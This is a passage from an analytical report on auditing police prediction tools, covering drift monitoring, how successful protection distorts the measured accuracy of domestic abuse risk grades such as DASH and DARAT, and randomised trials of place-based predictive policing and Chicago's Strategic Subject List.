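| Sudden jump | New version, threshold or outcome label; broken data feed; very few flags | Match the date to the change log; run the old version on the new data |
| Frozen value | Static file; failed update; copied result | Compare file dates; count the people who are new since the last audit |
| Falling precision, steady AUC | Rarer outcome; lower threshold | Check the base rate, calibration and share of people flagged |
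| Falling recall | Higher threshold; list of fixed length; new kinds of offender; lost records | Read the files of missed cases; count those with no score |
| Score that looks too good | Leakage; training cases in the test; coding error | Rebuild the variables as of the prediction date; test on new people |

The overlapping time windows that Avon and Somerset Police disclosed for its violence model could help auditors work out when a data feed broke. Suppose a new computer system stops linking suspects to robberies. The three-month count starts to fall immediately, but the 12-to-24-month count is unaffected for a year. If someone instead deletes old records or changes the code that defines robbery, the older counts can change at once. An auditor who plots the average of each variable by month can see which of these happened.

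Precision can fall while AUC stays the same if the outcome becomes rarer. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people offended and the model's precision was 30%. If only 25 of the next 1,000 people offend and the model ranks people as well as before, it will flag 15 of them and about 72 others, so precision will drop to 17%. Retraining would not make the outcome more common, though the force might need a higher threshold.

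A log containing only AUC would not show this change. *Revalidation*, an official British study of tools for predicting reoffending, uses separate conventions for reporting calibration and discrimination (how well a tool ranks people). A police log needs both, along with precision and recall at the threshold officers use.

Recall can also fall without the model getting worse. Suppose a team always takes the top 100 names from a list of 1,000 people, and those names include 30 of the 50 offenders on the list. If the number of offenders doubles to 100 and the model ranks people as well as before, the top 100 names will include about 50 of them. Recall falls from 60% to 50%, while precision rises from 30% to 50%. The force may need a larger team to cover more names.

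Lost data are a more serious cause. When police stopped using council data in the Bristol exploitation models, staff noticed that children they expected to see were missing from the lists. A monitor that tracked the number of records from each source would have shown the loss the day it happened.

An unusually good result needs as much investigation as a bad one, because a check triggered only by low scores will miss errors that inflate them. Futurism reports that the national violence model scored in the high 70s in early tests, but after the team found a coding error, it could predict gun or knife violence less than 20% of the time.

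### A monitoring routine

The force should save each person's score on the day the model produces it, along with the date, the version of the model, the threshold, and whether an officer could see the result. Someone can then recalculate any figure in the log. If the force saves only summary measures, a mistake in the audit software is almost impossible to find.

Auditors of a 12-month prediction must wait a year for the outcomes, plus perhaps three months for police to record the last offences. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged people will offend within a year, at an even rate. Auditors who checked after three months would find seven or eight of them and report a precision of about 8% instead of 30%. The most recent entries in a log will therefore look bad if the audit runs too early, and a reader could mistake this for a sudden failure of the model.

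The force can also spot possible problems before the one-year results are in by comparing each new group of flagged people with earlier groups at the same stage. If seven or eight in every 100 usually offend within three months, but only two of the latest 100 have done so, staff have a reason to investigate.

Inputs give an even earlier signal because the force can check them the day it calculates the scores. It should track the number of people scored, each variable's average and share of missing values, the share of people flagged, and the base rate once outcomes are known. It should also record every change to the software, the crime categories and the rules for linking a suspect to an offence.

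Lenders often watch for such changes with the population stability index. They divide scores into bands, compare the share of people in each band now with the share when they built the model, and add up the differences:

Index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 means that scores have changed little, but the share of people a police force flags can still rise substantially. Suppose a force flags everyone who scores 60 or above. The share of people scoring below 40 falls from 75% to 65%, the share scoring from 40 to 59 rises from 15% to 17%, and the share scoring 60 or above rises from 10% to 18%. The index is only 0.06, yet the force now flags 180 people in every 1,000 instead of 100. The force should therefore set a separate limit for the share flagged.

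Each measure in the log also needs a confidence interval. If nine of 100 flagged people offend, precision is 9%, but the plausible range for the true figure is roughly 5% to 16%. A rise from 9% to 12% on 100 flags is therefore almost no evidence that the model has improved. With 900 correct flags out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 8.5% and 9.6%.

Many months of similar results normally narrow the range only if they concern different people. If the burglary audit checked one list of 100 people every month for three years, it would have 36 results but still only 100 people. A live list has the same problem to a lesser extent if many names stay on it from month to month. An auditor should count each person once in a period, or use a method that accounts for the repetition.

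The force should set its alarm limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, staff who like a model can explain away each bad month. Suppose a model had a precision of 30% in validation and flags 100 new people each month. If nothing has changed, about 95% of monthly figures should fall between 21% and 39%, and nearly all of them between 16% and 44%.

The narrower limits would produce too many false alarms for a force with many models. Thirteen models with two measures each, checked monthly, give 312 results a year. About 16 of these would fall outside the narrower limits by chance, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The wider limits would give about one false alarm a year.

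Wide limits, however, can miss a slow decline. If true precision fell to 22%, most monthly figures would still be above 16%. To catch this, the force can also check the combined result for six months, or 600 flags. The equivalent lower limit is then about 24%, so if true precision stayed at 22%, the six-month figure would probably fall below the limit.

An alarm is useful only if a named person has to respond to it. The force told Wilding and Burgess that a police subject expert reviews each model before deployment, and that the force updates models or turns them off when it finds problems. That review happens too early to detect drift, and the published account includes no threshold at which the force must act. For each alarm, the force should record who investigated, what they found, and whether officers could still see the scores during the investigation.

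When a force abandons a model, it should stop the model's scoring and its audit on the same day, archive the results, and also record the date in the log. The force that journalists questioned about burglary would then have had a document to show them.

Avon and Somerset Police says it is "identifying an independent party" to review its models. The reviewer should start with the saved predictions, if the force has kept them, and recalculate a sample of the 36,000 scores before drawing conclusions from any of them.

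## Measuring accuracy when police action changes the outcome

Good predictions can look bad even in a complete and accurate performance log, because police try to prevent the harm they predict. This happens when police find a missing person before the predicted harm occurs, but researchers have studied the effect most closely in domestic abuse.

### How a prevented attack becomes a false alarm

Suppose officers grade 100 of 1,000 domestic abuse victims as high risk. Without protection, 40 of those 100 would suffer a serious attack within a year, and so would 60 of the other 900. Police protect only the 100, and the protection prevents half of the attacks on them:

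| | Without protection | What police record |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the 100 graded high | 40 | 20 |
| Attacks on the other 900 | 60 | 60 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 40% | 25% |

The grades are the same in both columns, but protection halved their measured precision. If protection had prevented every attack on the 100 people, precision and recall would both be zero. Officers who picked 100 people at random and did not protect them would have scored about 10% on both.

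A risk grade predicts what will happen to a victim if police do not protect them. Police see that outcome only for victims they leave unprotected. Researchers call this censoring, or the selective labels problem.

Protection can also bias the results the other way. A victim with a support worker may be more willing to report another attack, which would make the high grade look more accurate and the protection look less effective.

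### How officers score DASH

DASH has 27 questions, which the victim answers with yes, no or not known. Under the guidance, 14 or more yes answers suggest a high grade, but officers can use their own judgement. "High" means that serious harm could happen at any time, "medium" means that it is unlikely unless circumstances change, and "standard" means that nothing indicates it is likely. Police refer high-risk victims to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC), where local services agree a safety plan.

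Forces use the grades differently. Of the 28 forces for which the police inspectorate had figures in 2014, ten graded fewer than 10% of cases high risk and three graded more than 80% high risk. Differences in the danger victims faced can't explain a gap that large, so results from one force may not apply to another.

### How well DASH predicts serious violence

In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) tested DASH on records from a large city force. Their main sample was 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners who had not come to police attention together in the previous two years. The outcome was a violent or sexual crime, at least as serious as an assault causing injury, against the same victim within a year. This happened in 5.6% of cases.

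Officers graded 3.7% of cases as high risk. They gave that grade to 5.7% of the victims who later suffered serious harm (the recall) and to 3.5% of those who did not. The AUC of the three grades was 0.544, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

A regression that used only the victims' answers did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.596. When it flagged as many people as the officers had, its precision was 10.2%, compared with 8.1% for officers. The answers themselves therefore contain little information about who will suffer serious harm. The victim's fear and reports that the abuse was getting worse influenced officers most. The abuser's criminal record and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health were better predictors, though still weak.

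Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found much the same in Greater Manchester. They included repeat calls from the same couple, so their base rate was higher, at 11.8%. The outcome was a reported domestic incident involving violence with injury or a sexual offence within a year. Their test sample gives these counts:

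| Officer's grade | Repeat violence | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 215 | 1,165 | 1,380 |
| Medium or standard | 1,702 | 13,121 | 14,823 |
| Total | 1,917 | 14,286 | 16,203 |

The precision is 15.6%, the recall 11.2% and the AUC 0.515. Other domestic abuse questionnaires mostly have average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67.

The researchers then trained random forests, giving a missed case about ten times the weight of a false alarm. A forest that used DASH answers and two years of criminal history missed 561 of the 1,917 repeat attacks. One that used criminal history alone missed 587, so the DASH answers added little.

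Such models find more repeat attacks than DASH mostly because they flag more people. The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, credits them with finding up to 1,234 repeat attacks that DASH missed, but the published error rates imply that the combined model flagged about 7,000 cases, five times as many as the officers did. About 19% of the cases it flagged were followed by a repeat attack, a higher share than for the officers' flags, so it also ranked cases better. When the researchers limited a model based on DASH answers to the officers' number of flags, it found only about 70 more repeat attacks than the officers did.

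In August 2025 Jess Phillips, then the minister responsible for policy on violence against women, admitted that DASH "doesn't work", according to the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*. Police chiefs had decided in 2022 to move to DARA, a newer questionnaire from the College of Policing, but 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC were still using DASH. The government has asked SafeLives, the charity that first developed DASH, to collect views on the wider system. According to SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH*, this work is not a review or rewrite of DASH.

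### How much successful protection could hide

The Manchester counts can be used to work out how much of DASH's poor record could be due to protection that worked. The table below assumes that police protected only the 1,380 people graded high. Each row shows how accurate the high grades would really have been if protection had prevented a given share of the attacks on them:

| Share of attacks prevented | High-graded people who would have been attacked | Precision | Recall | AUC |
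|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 16% | 11% | 0.52 |
| A quarter | 287 | 21% | 14% | 0.53 |
| Half | 430 | 31% | 20% | 0.57 |
| Three-quarters | 860 | 62% | 34% | 0.65 |
| 84% (the most possible) | 1,380 | 100% | 45% | 0.72 |

In the last row, we assume that everyone graded high would have been attacked without protection. Even then, officers would have missed more than half of the victims, so successful protection cannot explain the low recall. Successful protection could explain much of the low precision, because precision doubles if protection prevented half of the attacks.

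Turner and colleagues similarly argue that officers graded so few cases high that even very effective protection could not have changed the results dramatically. This holds for recall, which would rise only from 5.7% to about 11% in their data if protection had halved the attacks in those cases. They also added criminal charges and other case outcomes to their model and found almost no change in AUC. That check is weaker, because adding a variable for what police did cannot put the attacks they prevented back into the data.

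The table's first row is probably closest to the truth. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) compared similar cases that police had treated differently. It found that charging the abuser substantially reduced repeat violence, but the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect.

*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024), a set of slides on this research, puts the reductions at 5 percentage points for charges and 0.7 points for the protection that follows a high grade. If police had charged the abuser in every high-risk case, adding both figures back would raise precision from 15.6% to about 21%. That precision is still low, and the estimate depends on the comparison having been fair.

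### The 2026 study of officers' judgement

Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, tried to correct officers' results for attacks that police action had prevented. The 2024 slides describe an earlier stage of the study, when the data covered about 154,000 incidents between male and female partners or former partners in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019. The researchers measured individual skill only for officers with at least 100 cases.

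The correction uses a causal forest, a set of decision trees that estimates how much an intervention changes the risk in each kind of case. It works like this:

1. The forest compares cases with similar records, some with the intervention and some without, and estimates how much the intervention reduced the risk of violence.
2. The researchers combine that estimate with what police recorded to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.
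3. They mark the officers' grades against the reconstructed outcomes.

Suppose 15 of 100 protected women with similar records are attacked again, and the forest estimates that protection reduced their risk by 10 percentage points. Without protection, an estimated 25 would have been attacked, so 10 more of the high grades count as correct.

In the 2024 results, the correction raised the officers' rate of correct flags and lowered their rate of false alarms, as expected, but their skill still looked fairly low. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier reached the same conclusion in 2026, finding that performance was in some cases worse than chance even after the correction.

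Worse than chance means that the people graded high were less likely to suffer violence than the people graded lower. With few cases, this can happen by chance alone. If 12 of an officer's 100 cases would lead to violence and the officer grades ten at random as high, the chance that none of the 12 will be graded high is about one in four. Results for single officers therefore need wide margins of error.

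To find where officers went wrong, the researchers compared how much each DASH answer raised the chance of a high grade with how much it raised the risk of violence. In the 2024 results, officers overreacted most to threats to kill. Such a threat raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the risk of violence. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to children and 8.4 points for an injury to the victim.

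Officers also seemed to judge cases by how closely they resembled a typical dangerous one, an error called representativeness bias. Rare warning signs, such as strangulation or the use of a weapon, made a high grade more likely. The abuser's drug or alcohol problems did not affect the grade, although they predicted repeat violence and were present in nearly 40% of incidents. As a result, officers left many victims at risk without protection.

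The 2026 paper adds evidence that officers sort cases into broad categories and attend to only some of the information they have. It also finds that more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information that the questionnaire does not capture, while less skilled officers used such information in ways that made their predictions worse. Some officers' judgement can therefore be useful even when the average accuracy across officers is close to chance.

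The evidence for overreaction is weaker than it looks, because the study's outcome measure leaves out some of what officers are asked to consider. A high grade is a warning of serious harm, including death, but the study counted a broken nose and a near-fatal stabbing equally. If threats to kill predict murder better than they predict violence in general, officers may be right to give them extra weight. A separate test on homicides and the gravest injuries would help, but even a large force has few such cases.

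More fundamentally, the correction fails if officers gave high grades for unrecorded reasons that also made violence more likely. Suppose two groups of women have identical police records, but officers notice smashed doors in the homes of one group and grade those women high. Protection cuts their risk from 20% to 10%. The other women get no protection, and their risk is 10%. Because both groups would have the same rate of violence, the forest would estimate that protection had no effect.

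Grogger argues that the records are detailed enough to prevent this, and that any remaining differences may balance out if officers rely on hunches. But the 2026 finding about skilled officers suggests that some of those hunches are good. If the extra information these officers use is also missing from police records, the correction is too small for the officers who predict best. The finding that officers miss most future victims would still hold, as the table of possible effects showed, but the finding that some do worse than chance is less secure.

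Officers have had little chance to improve. Earlier research in three forces found that few could recall any training in risk assessment and that they rarely got feedback. Grogger doubts that training would be enough and argues for replacing officers' judgement with algorithms. The Manchester results support using a model to rank domestic abuse cases, but replacing officers' judgement altogether would lose what skilled officers notice.

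### DARAT's lead over DASH

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police report a much larger improvement over DASH from DARAT, a model they are developing. By DARAT's own definitions, DASH was 46.83% accurate and an initial version of DARAT was about 20 percentage points more accurate, or right about two-thirds of the time. The forces also say it is nearly three times as sensitive as DASH to the most harmful outcomes.

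Those definitions favour DARAT, because its developers trained it to predict outcomes defined this way. Suppose 300 of 1,000 cases lead to another domestic offence within a year, but only a minor one. Officers grade 250 of the 300 as standard risk because nothing suggests serious harm, which is reasonable under DASH. Under DARAT's definitions these cases are medium risk, so all 250 grades count as errors. That alone would lower DASH's accuracy by 25 percentage points, which is more than DARAT's lead.

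The accuracy figure also needs a baseline. If two-thirds of cases lead to no further domestic offence, a model that graded every case standard would be as accurate as DARAT. The forces have not published the share of cases in each category or the number each tool graded high. Without the second figure, readers cannot rule out that the gain in sensitivity came from grading more cases high.

A fairer test would use an outcome that neither tool was designed around, such as a death or an injury needing hospital treatment, and have each tool flag the same number of people. The forces could also teach a group of officers DARAT's definitions and compare their grades with DARAT's. DARAT may well still do better, since the Manchester models also did better than officers.

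DARAT's developers acknowledge that past police action may have changed the outcomes in their data. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police assume that the effect was small because so little is known about what prevents domestic abuse. This assumption fits the Manchester evidence, but it would no longer be safe if DARAT led to better protection.

Successful police protection would distort the data used to train the next version of the model. Suppose 20% of victims who report strangulation suffer another serious attack. Police then start protecting all of them, and the rate falls to 5%. A model retrained on the new records would treat strangulation as a sign of low risk. If police trusted its scores and withdrew the protection, the rate would rise again.

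The usual solution is a hold-out group, a set of cases in which police do not act on the model's scores. The forces call this "more ethically complicated" in domestic abuse cases, and say they must find a solution before they use any model live.

### Which remedy a force could use

Each of the four main remedies needs a different assumption:

| Remedy | What the auditor does | What has to be true |
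|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Calculates accuracy for the smallest and largest possible effects of protection | Protection does not increase recorded violence |
| Similar cases treated differently | Compares protected and unprotected people with matching records | Officers had no unrecorded reason for the grade that also predicts harm |
| Variation between officers | Compares the cases of strict and lenient graders | Both groups get similar cases and differ only in how they grade |
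| Randomised response | Draws lots to decide who gets extra protection | Staff follow the draw, and the force detects harm equally well in both groups |

Any force could calculate bounds with only a spreadsheet and the four counts in the confusion matrix. The range may be wide, as it was for precision in Manchester, but it can still be enough to determine whether officers or a model miss too many people. To narrow the range, the force needs evidence of how well its own protection works.

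A force can also repeat a simple check from Grogger and colleagues' 2020 study, which removed all the high-risk cases and retrained the models. The results barely changed, so protection had probably not distorted what the models learned. The check cannot show whether the high-risk grades were right, because it leaves out those cases.

Comparing similar cases takes a skilled analyst, detailed records and many thousands of incidents, so most forces would need a university partner. It also takes both protected and unprotected cases of each kind. If officers grade every strangulation case as high risk, for example, there are no unprotected strangulation cases to compare with.

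If chance decides which officer attends each call, comparing strict officers with lenient ones avoids the problem of unrecorded information. Suppose strict officers grade 15% of cases high, lenient officers grade 5% high, and each group handles 8,000 cases. The strict group then gives 800 more high grades, so 800 more people are protected. If it also has 80 fewer repeat attacks, protection prevented about one attack for every ten extra people protected. But even with 16,000 cases in total, a difference of 80 would be only just distinguishable from chance.

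Police do not send officers to incidents at random. An officer who works Saturday nights in a city centre sees different cases from one who works weekday mornings in a village. Comparing officers on the same shift at the same station would help, but it leaves fewer cases. Even the busiest officer in the 2020 Manchester data had handled only 282 domestic abuse calls. Strict officers may also arrest more people, and the method would then count the effect of those arrests as an effect of protection.

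Randomising the police response needs the weakest assumptions but raises the hardest ethical question, since few people would accept a lottery that left a woman in obvious danger without help. A force could instead keep protecting everyone graded high-risk and offer the same protection to a random half of medium-risk victims. Nobody would lose protection they already get, and the force could count how many of the other half are attacked without the extra help. The result might not apply to high-risk victims, but it would be a better estimate of protection's effect than a guess.

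Hiding a model's scores from staff during testing stops the model from influencing outcomes, but officers' own risk grades still affect them. All of these methods except bounds also require the force to record what protection each person received and when it began. The force can't infer this from the risk grade alone, because some high-risk victims refuse help and some medium-risk victims get it.

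## Testing whether acting on predictions prevents harm

An accurate model can still fail to prevent any harm. To find out whether a model prevents harm, a force has to compare outcomes with and without officers having its predictions. Several American forces have done this, mostly with models that forecast where crime will occur, and have found little clear benefit.

### From a score to a prevented crime

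A prediction prevents harm only if all of these things happen:

1. The model identifies people or places that officers would otherwise have missed.
2. An officer sees the prediction in time to act on it.
3. The officer does something different because of it.
4. That action reduces harm.

Accuracy tests cover only part of the first step. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes how the later steps can fail. A forecast for all of next week may be too vague for a patrol to use, officers may ignore it, or their response may not work. A large percentage gain in accuracy can also mean little in practice. A method that finds six of a city's future killers instead of one is 500% better but could still miss nearly all of them.

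Each step from prediction to prevention reduces the number of crimes the software can prevent, and these reductions multiply. Suppose a police division expects 1,000 burglaries and car crimes over a few months, and 60 of them happen in places the software flags. Officers are nearby for half of the 60, and their presence prevents one in five of those, so the software prevents six crimes. An analyst's map half as accurate would have prevented three. Crime totals of this size vary by about 60 in either direction by chance, so they would not show a difference of three crimes.

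### Measuring the accuracy of place forecasts

The hit rate of a place-based model is the share of crimes that occur inside the areas it flags, which is its recall. A model can raise its hit rate by flagging more of the map, so researchers also use the prediction accuracy index:

Prediction accuracy index = hit rate ÷ share of the total area flagged

The index is lift applied to land instead of people, so random flags would score 1 on average.

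In a test in Maidstone, Kent, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), an algorithm chose 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, for each 12-hour shift. The boxes covered 0.45 of the division's 393 square kilometres, or 0.1145%. Of 615 crimes, 60 happened inside a box chosen for that shift, a hit rate of 9.8%. Dividing the hit rate by the percentage of the area covered gives an index of about 85.

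The same algorithm scored only 3.5 in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where its hit rate was 4.7%. Most of the difference comes from geography. Southwest covers 34 square kilometres, so 20 boxes take up 1.3% of it, and a perfect forecast would score about 75. In Maidstone, a perfect forecast would score about 870. The index is useful for comparing two methods in one area, but not for comparing areas.

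Some people use "hit rate" to mean precision, the share of predictions that come true, which can be very different from the share of crimes that were predicted. In the 58-day Maidstone test, the algorithm drew about 2,300 boxes to predict those 60 crimes, and at least 38 of every 39 boxes had no crime in them.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) measured how often predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, came true. The software came from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. Journalists compared 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with the town's crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Each prediction was for one type of crime in a place that police did not patrol, so the low number can't be explained by patrols preventing the predicted crimes.

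With a success rate below 0.5%, an officer would have gained little from following the predictions. An officer who visited 230 flagged places would have expected to find about one of the predicted crimes. Such a low rate does not prove that the software was worse than chance, because any one type of crime is rare in a small area on a given day.

The prediction efficiency index is a fairer measure of how much better a forecast could have been. It divides the number of crimes in the flagged areas by the most that any areas of the same size could have caught. In a Philadelphia trial, on days with at least one crime to predict, the software caught on average between 18% and 33% of what a perfect forecast would have, depending on which of the five districts it covered.

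### Shreveport: predictions against ordinary crime maps

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing over seven months in 2012. The research organisation RAND assessed it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Three of the six districts, chosen at random, received maps of the blocks most likely to have a property crime in the next month. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had money for overtime patrols.

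Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the group with predictions and by about 24 in the other group, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to settle the question. The draw could have divided the districts in only 12 ways, so even the best possible result for the predictions would have had a one in 12 chance of arising by luck, which is above the usual limit of one in 20.

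The predictions also gave officers little new information. The same blocks came up month after month, and some officers looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were.

How officers used the maps may have mattered more. One command was responsible for two of the three districts that used predictions and spent about 4,100 officer-hours on the scheme, while the other spent about 1,200 in the third. In the first command, officers questioned people they found breaking minor laws and asked residents about recent burglaries. Property crime there fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months, but this advantage disappeared later as officers spent fewer hours on the scheme.

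The 35% fall is a reason to test those tactics again, but it is weak evidence that the predictions helped. RAND found it by dividing up the results after the main comparison had shown no effect, and the officers might have done just as well with ordinary maps.

### Los Angeles and Kent: an algorithm against analysts

In Los Angeles, a random draw determined each day whether officers received boxes to patrol chosen by PredPol's algorithm or by a crime analyst. The trial covered 510 days across three divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers didn't know the boxes were chosen in two different ways. They went to the boxes when they had time, for a total of about ten hours a day in each division.

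The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In Southwest, its boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers did not have them, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes.

The evidence that the algorithm prevented more crime is much weaker. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, but this compares average patrols with no patrols in the boxes. The figure comes from a regression of each day's crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, and those minutes were not randomly assigned. Officers had less free time on days with more calls, so patrol time would tend to be low when crime was high, even if the patrols deterred nobody.

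A 7.4% reduction is also too large to come only from preventing crime inside the boxes. If the algorithm's boxes in Southwest contained 4.7% of crimes, preventing all of them would have cut crime there by 4.7%, so the patrols would have had to deter crime outside the boxes too. Mohler and colleagues suggest that this happens because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours.

For the analysts' boxes, the estimated effect per minute was about half as large and not statistically significant. This does not show that the algorithm did better, because a gap of that size would arise by chance more than four times in ten, given the published margins of error.

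The trial assigned days at random to the algorithm or the analysts, so the proper comparison is between the two sets of days, and it shows almost no difference. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The published totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared. The regression implies a difference of about 20 crimes in Foothill, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The algorithm may have prevented slightly more crime than the analysts did, but the trial doesn't establish that.

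Two of the study's seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more were on its board of advisors, all of which the paper declares.

The Kent part of the study tested only accuracy. In Maidstone the algorithm's hit rate was 9.8% and the analyst's was 6.8%; in Sevenoaks they were 6.8% and 4.0%. Officers never received either set of boxes, so R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* wrongly describes the study as showing a modest reduction in crime in Kent.

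### Philadelphia: three ways to use a forecast

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for police to act on a forecast. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Software called HunchLab chose three squares, each 500 feet across, in each district for an eight-hour shift. In one group, officers heard about the squares at roll-call. A second group also had a marked police car assigned to the squares, and a third had an unmarked car instead. The last group policed as usual without the software.

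The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015, then violent crime for three months. The researchers also counted crimes in the surrounding blocks, because officers had to drive through neighbouring streets to patrol the squares.

Districts with a marked car had 31% fewer property crimes in the areas predicted to have crime than the model estimated they would have had without the car. But the plausible range ran from 73% fewer to 78% more, so the result could easily be chance. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars showed no benefit.

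Even if the 31% is real, it represents very few crimes. The five districts without the software had 68 property crimes in the target areas over the three months, or about 14 each. A 31% reduction would prevent about four per district. The car would spend some 720 hours on this, or about 170 hours for each crime prevented. (Property crime also appeared to fall in the eight hours after the patrols, which would improve the return, but that result wasn't statistically significant either.)

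Violent crime was too rare for a useful test, with only 24 offences in the equivalent areas. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, a US Justice Department assessment, reports a statistically significant rise in violence in the districts with roll-call briefings, but in the experiment's own paper, the rise is 56% and could be due to chance.

The trial's results probably understate what the software could do, because the software had to choose three squares in every district, including quiet ones. Its makers had also added some randomness to its choices, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring.

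### Why the trials differ

The three field trials asked different questions:

| Trial | What the random draw decided | Extra patrols | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | Which districts used predictions | In both groups | Do predictions work better than maps of recent crime? |
| Los Angeles | Whose boxes officers received that day | In neither group | Does an algorithm work better than an analyst? |
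| Philadelphia | How each district responded to predictions | Only in districts with a dedicated car | Does patrolling predicted places work better than normal policing? |

An effect is easier to find when the comparison group gets no extra patrols, because patrolling high-crime places often reduces crime, whoever picks the places. If the marked cars in Philadelphia did prevent crime, they might have done the same at hot spots from an ordinary map. A trial could separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the extra patrols by comparing three groups: normal policing, extra patrols at ordinary hot spots, and the same number of extra patrols at predicted ones.

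All three trials also had too few crimes to detect a modest effect. Small boxes make this worse because few crimes occur in each one. Taylor and two colleagues, writing about the Philadelphia trial, suggest that researchers consider larger areas. This would give a trial more crimes to count but make the forecast less precise and spread the patrols more thinly.

The evidence doesn't rule out a small benefit from place-based predictions. But these trials give a police force that already maps its recent crime no good reason to expect much more from buying forecasting software.

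### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people instead of places. The first version used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted how many of the people arrested with that person had later been killed, and how many of the people arrested with those associates had also been killed. In March 2013, police headquarters sent district commanders a list of 426 people, with almost no guidance on what to do about them.

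Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it, which was possible because staff had left off some people with high scores. After adjusting for other differences, they found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed over the next year. Those on the list were more likely to have recorded contact with police, but not more likely to be arrested overall.

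People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. The police department attributed the difference to detectives looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought this more likely than the list causing people to shoot someone, but they had dates for only five of the nine shootings and could not rule out the second explanation.

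If detectives did use the list this way, it helped make its own predictions come true, so arrests are a poor measure of its accuracy.

The study also shows that such a list can prevent few homicides if it misses most victims. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. Protecting everyone on it perfectly would have prevented three deaths, and halving their risk would have prevented one or two, which is too few for a study of 426 people to detect.

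Chicago's homicides fell by about four a month after the list came in, but the decline had begun before then. When the researchers repeated the calculation with false start dates in the preceding months, they found similar falls. A police force that claims success from a simple before-and-after comparison should have to pass the same check.

The list later grew far beyond its original purpose. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. Officers wrote scores into arrest reports, and police shared the scores with the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors.

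The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect almost two and a half years of arrests and shootings. By the time RAND published its study of the model's first version, the police department said it was already using the fifth, so the results came too late to influence that version. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

Police withdrew the programme on 1 November 2019. They had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it, but the grant funding had run out, and the department had never obtained the algorithm from the university that built it.

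### What officers do with scores

Officers often ignore predictions. Between October 2013 and June 2014, researchers watched 48 presentations by Chicago commanders to senior officers, and the commanders did not mention the list in 69% of them. Bristol staff stopped using scores they distrusted. Ignoring a score can be sensible if it is wrong or repeats what officers already know, but the model then cannot prevent any harm.

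Some officers misunderstand what a score means. One Chicago commander told the inspector general's office that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but 16% of people on the fifth version of the list were confirmed gang members. Two commanders said they knew of no formal training.

Officers can also defer to a score too readily. Spain's VioGén system calculates a risk grade for victims of domestic violence from a form that police complete. In the original version, officers could raise the grade but not lower it. Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the calculated grade in about 95% of cases. Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025, so the figure may no longer apply.

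A 95% acceptance rate could mean that officers defer to the calculated grade, or that they might have reached the same grade themselves in most of those cases. To find out, someone would have to record each officer's own grade before showing them the calculated one.

An auditor can partly judge officers' overrides of a model from existing records. Suppose a model grades 1,000 domestic abuse cases as medium risk, and officers raise 50 to high. If serious violence follows in eight of the 50 (16%) but only 38 of the other 950 (4%), the officers noticed something the model did not capture. The skilled officers in the Manchester research seem to have done this. If violence follows in only two of the 50 (4%), the overrides look useless, but protecting the victims in those cases may have prevented some attacks.

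Letting officers raise a risk grade but not lower it stops them from dismissing a real danger, but also from correcting an obvious false alarm, which then uses up protection that another victim may need.

### A small trial of officers' decisions

A force can test how scores affect decisions using closed cases, without putting anyone at risk. Suppose 40 officers each read 50 old domestic abuse cases, with only the information police had at the time. The model must not have used these cases in training. For each case:

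1. The officer grades the risk as high or not high.
2. The computer randomly decides whether to show the model's grade.
3. The officer gives a final grade, whether or not the model's grade appeared.

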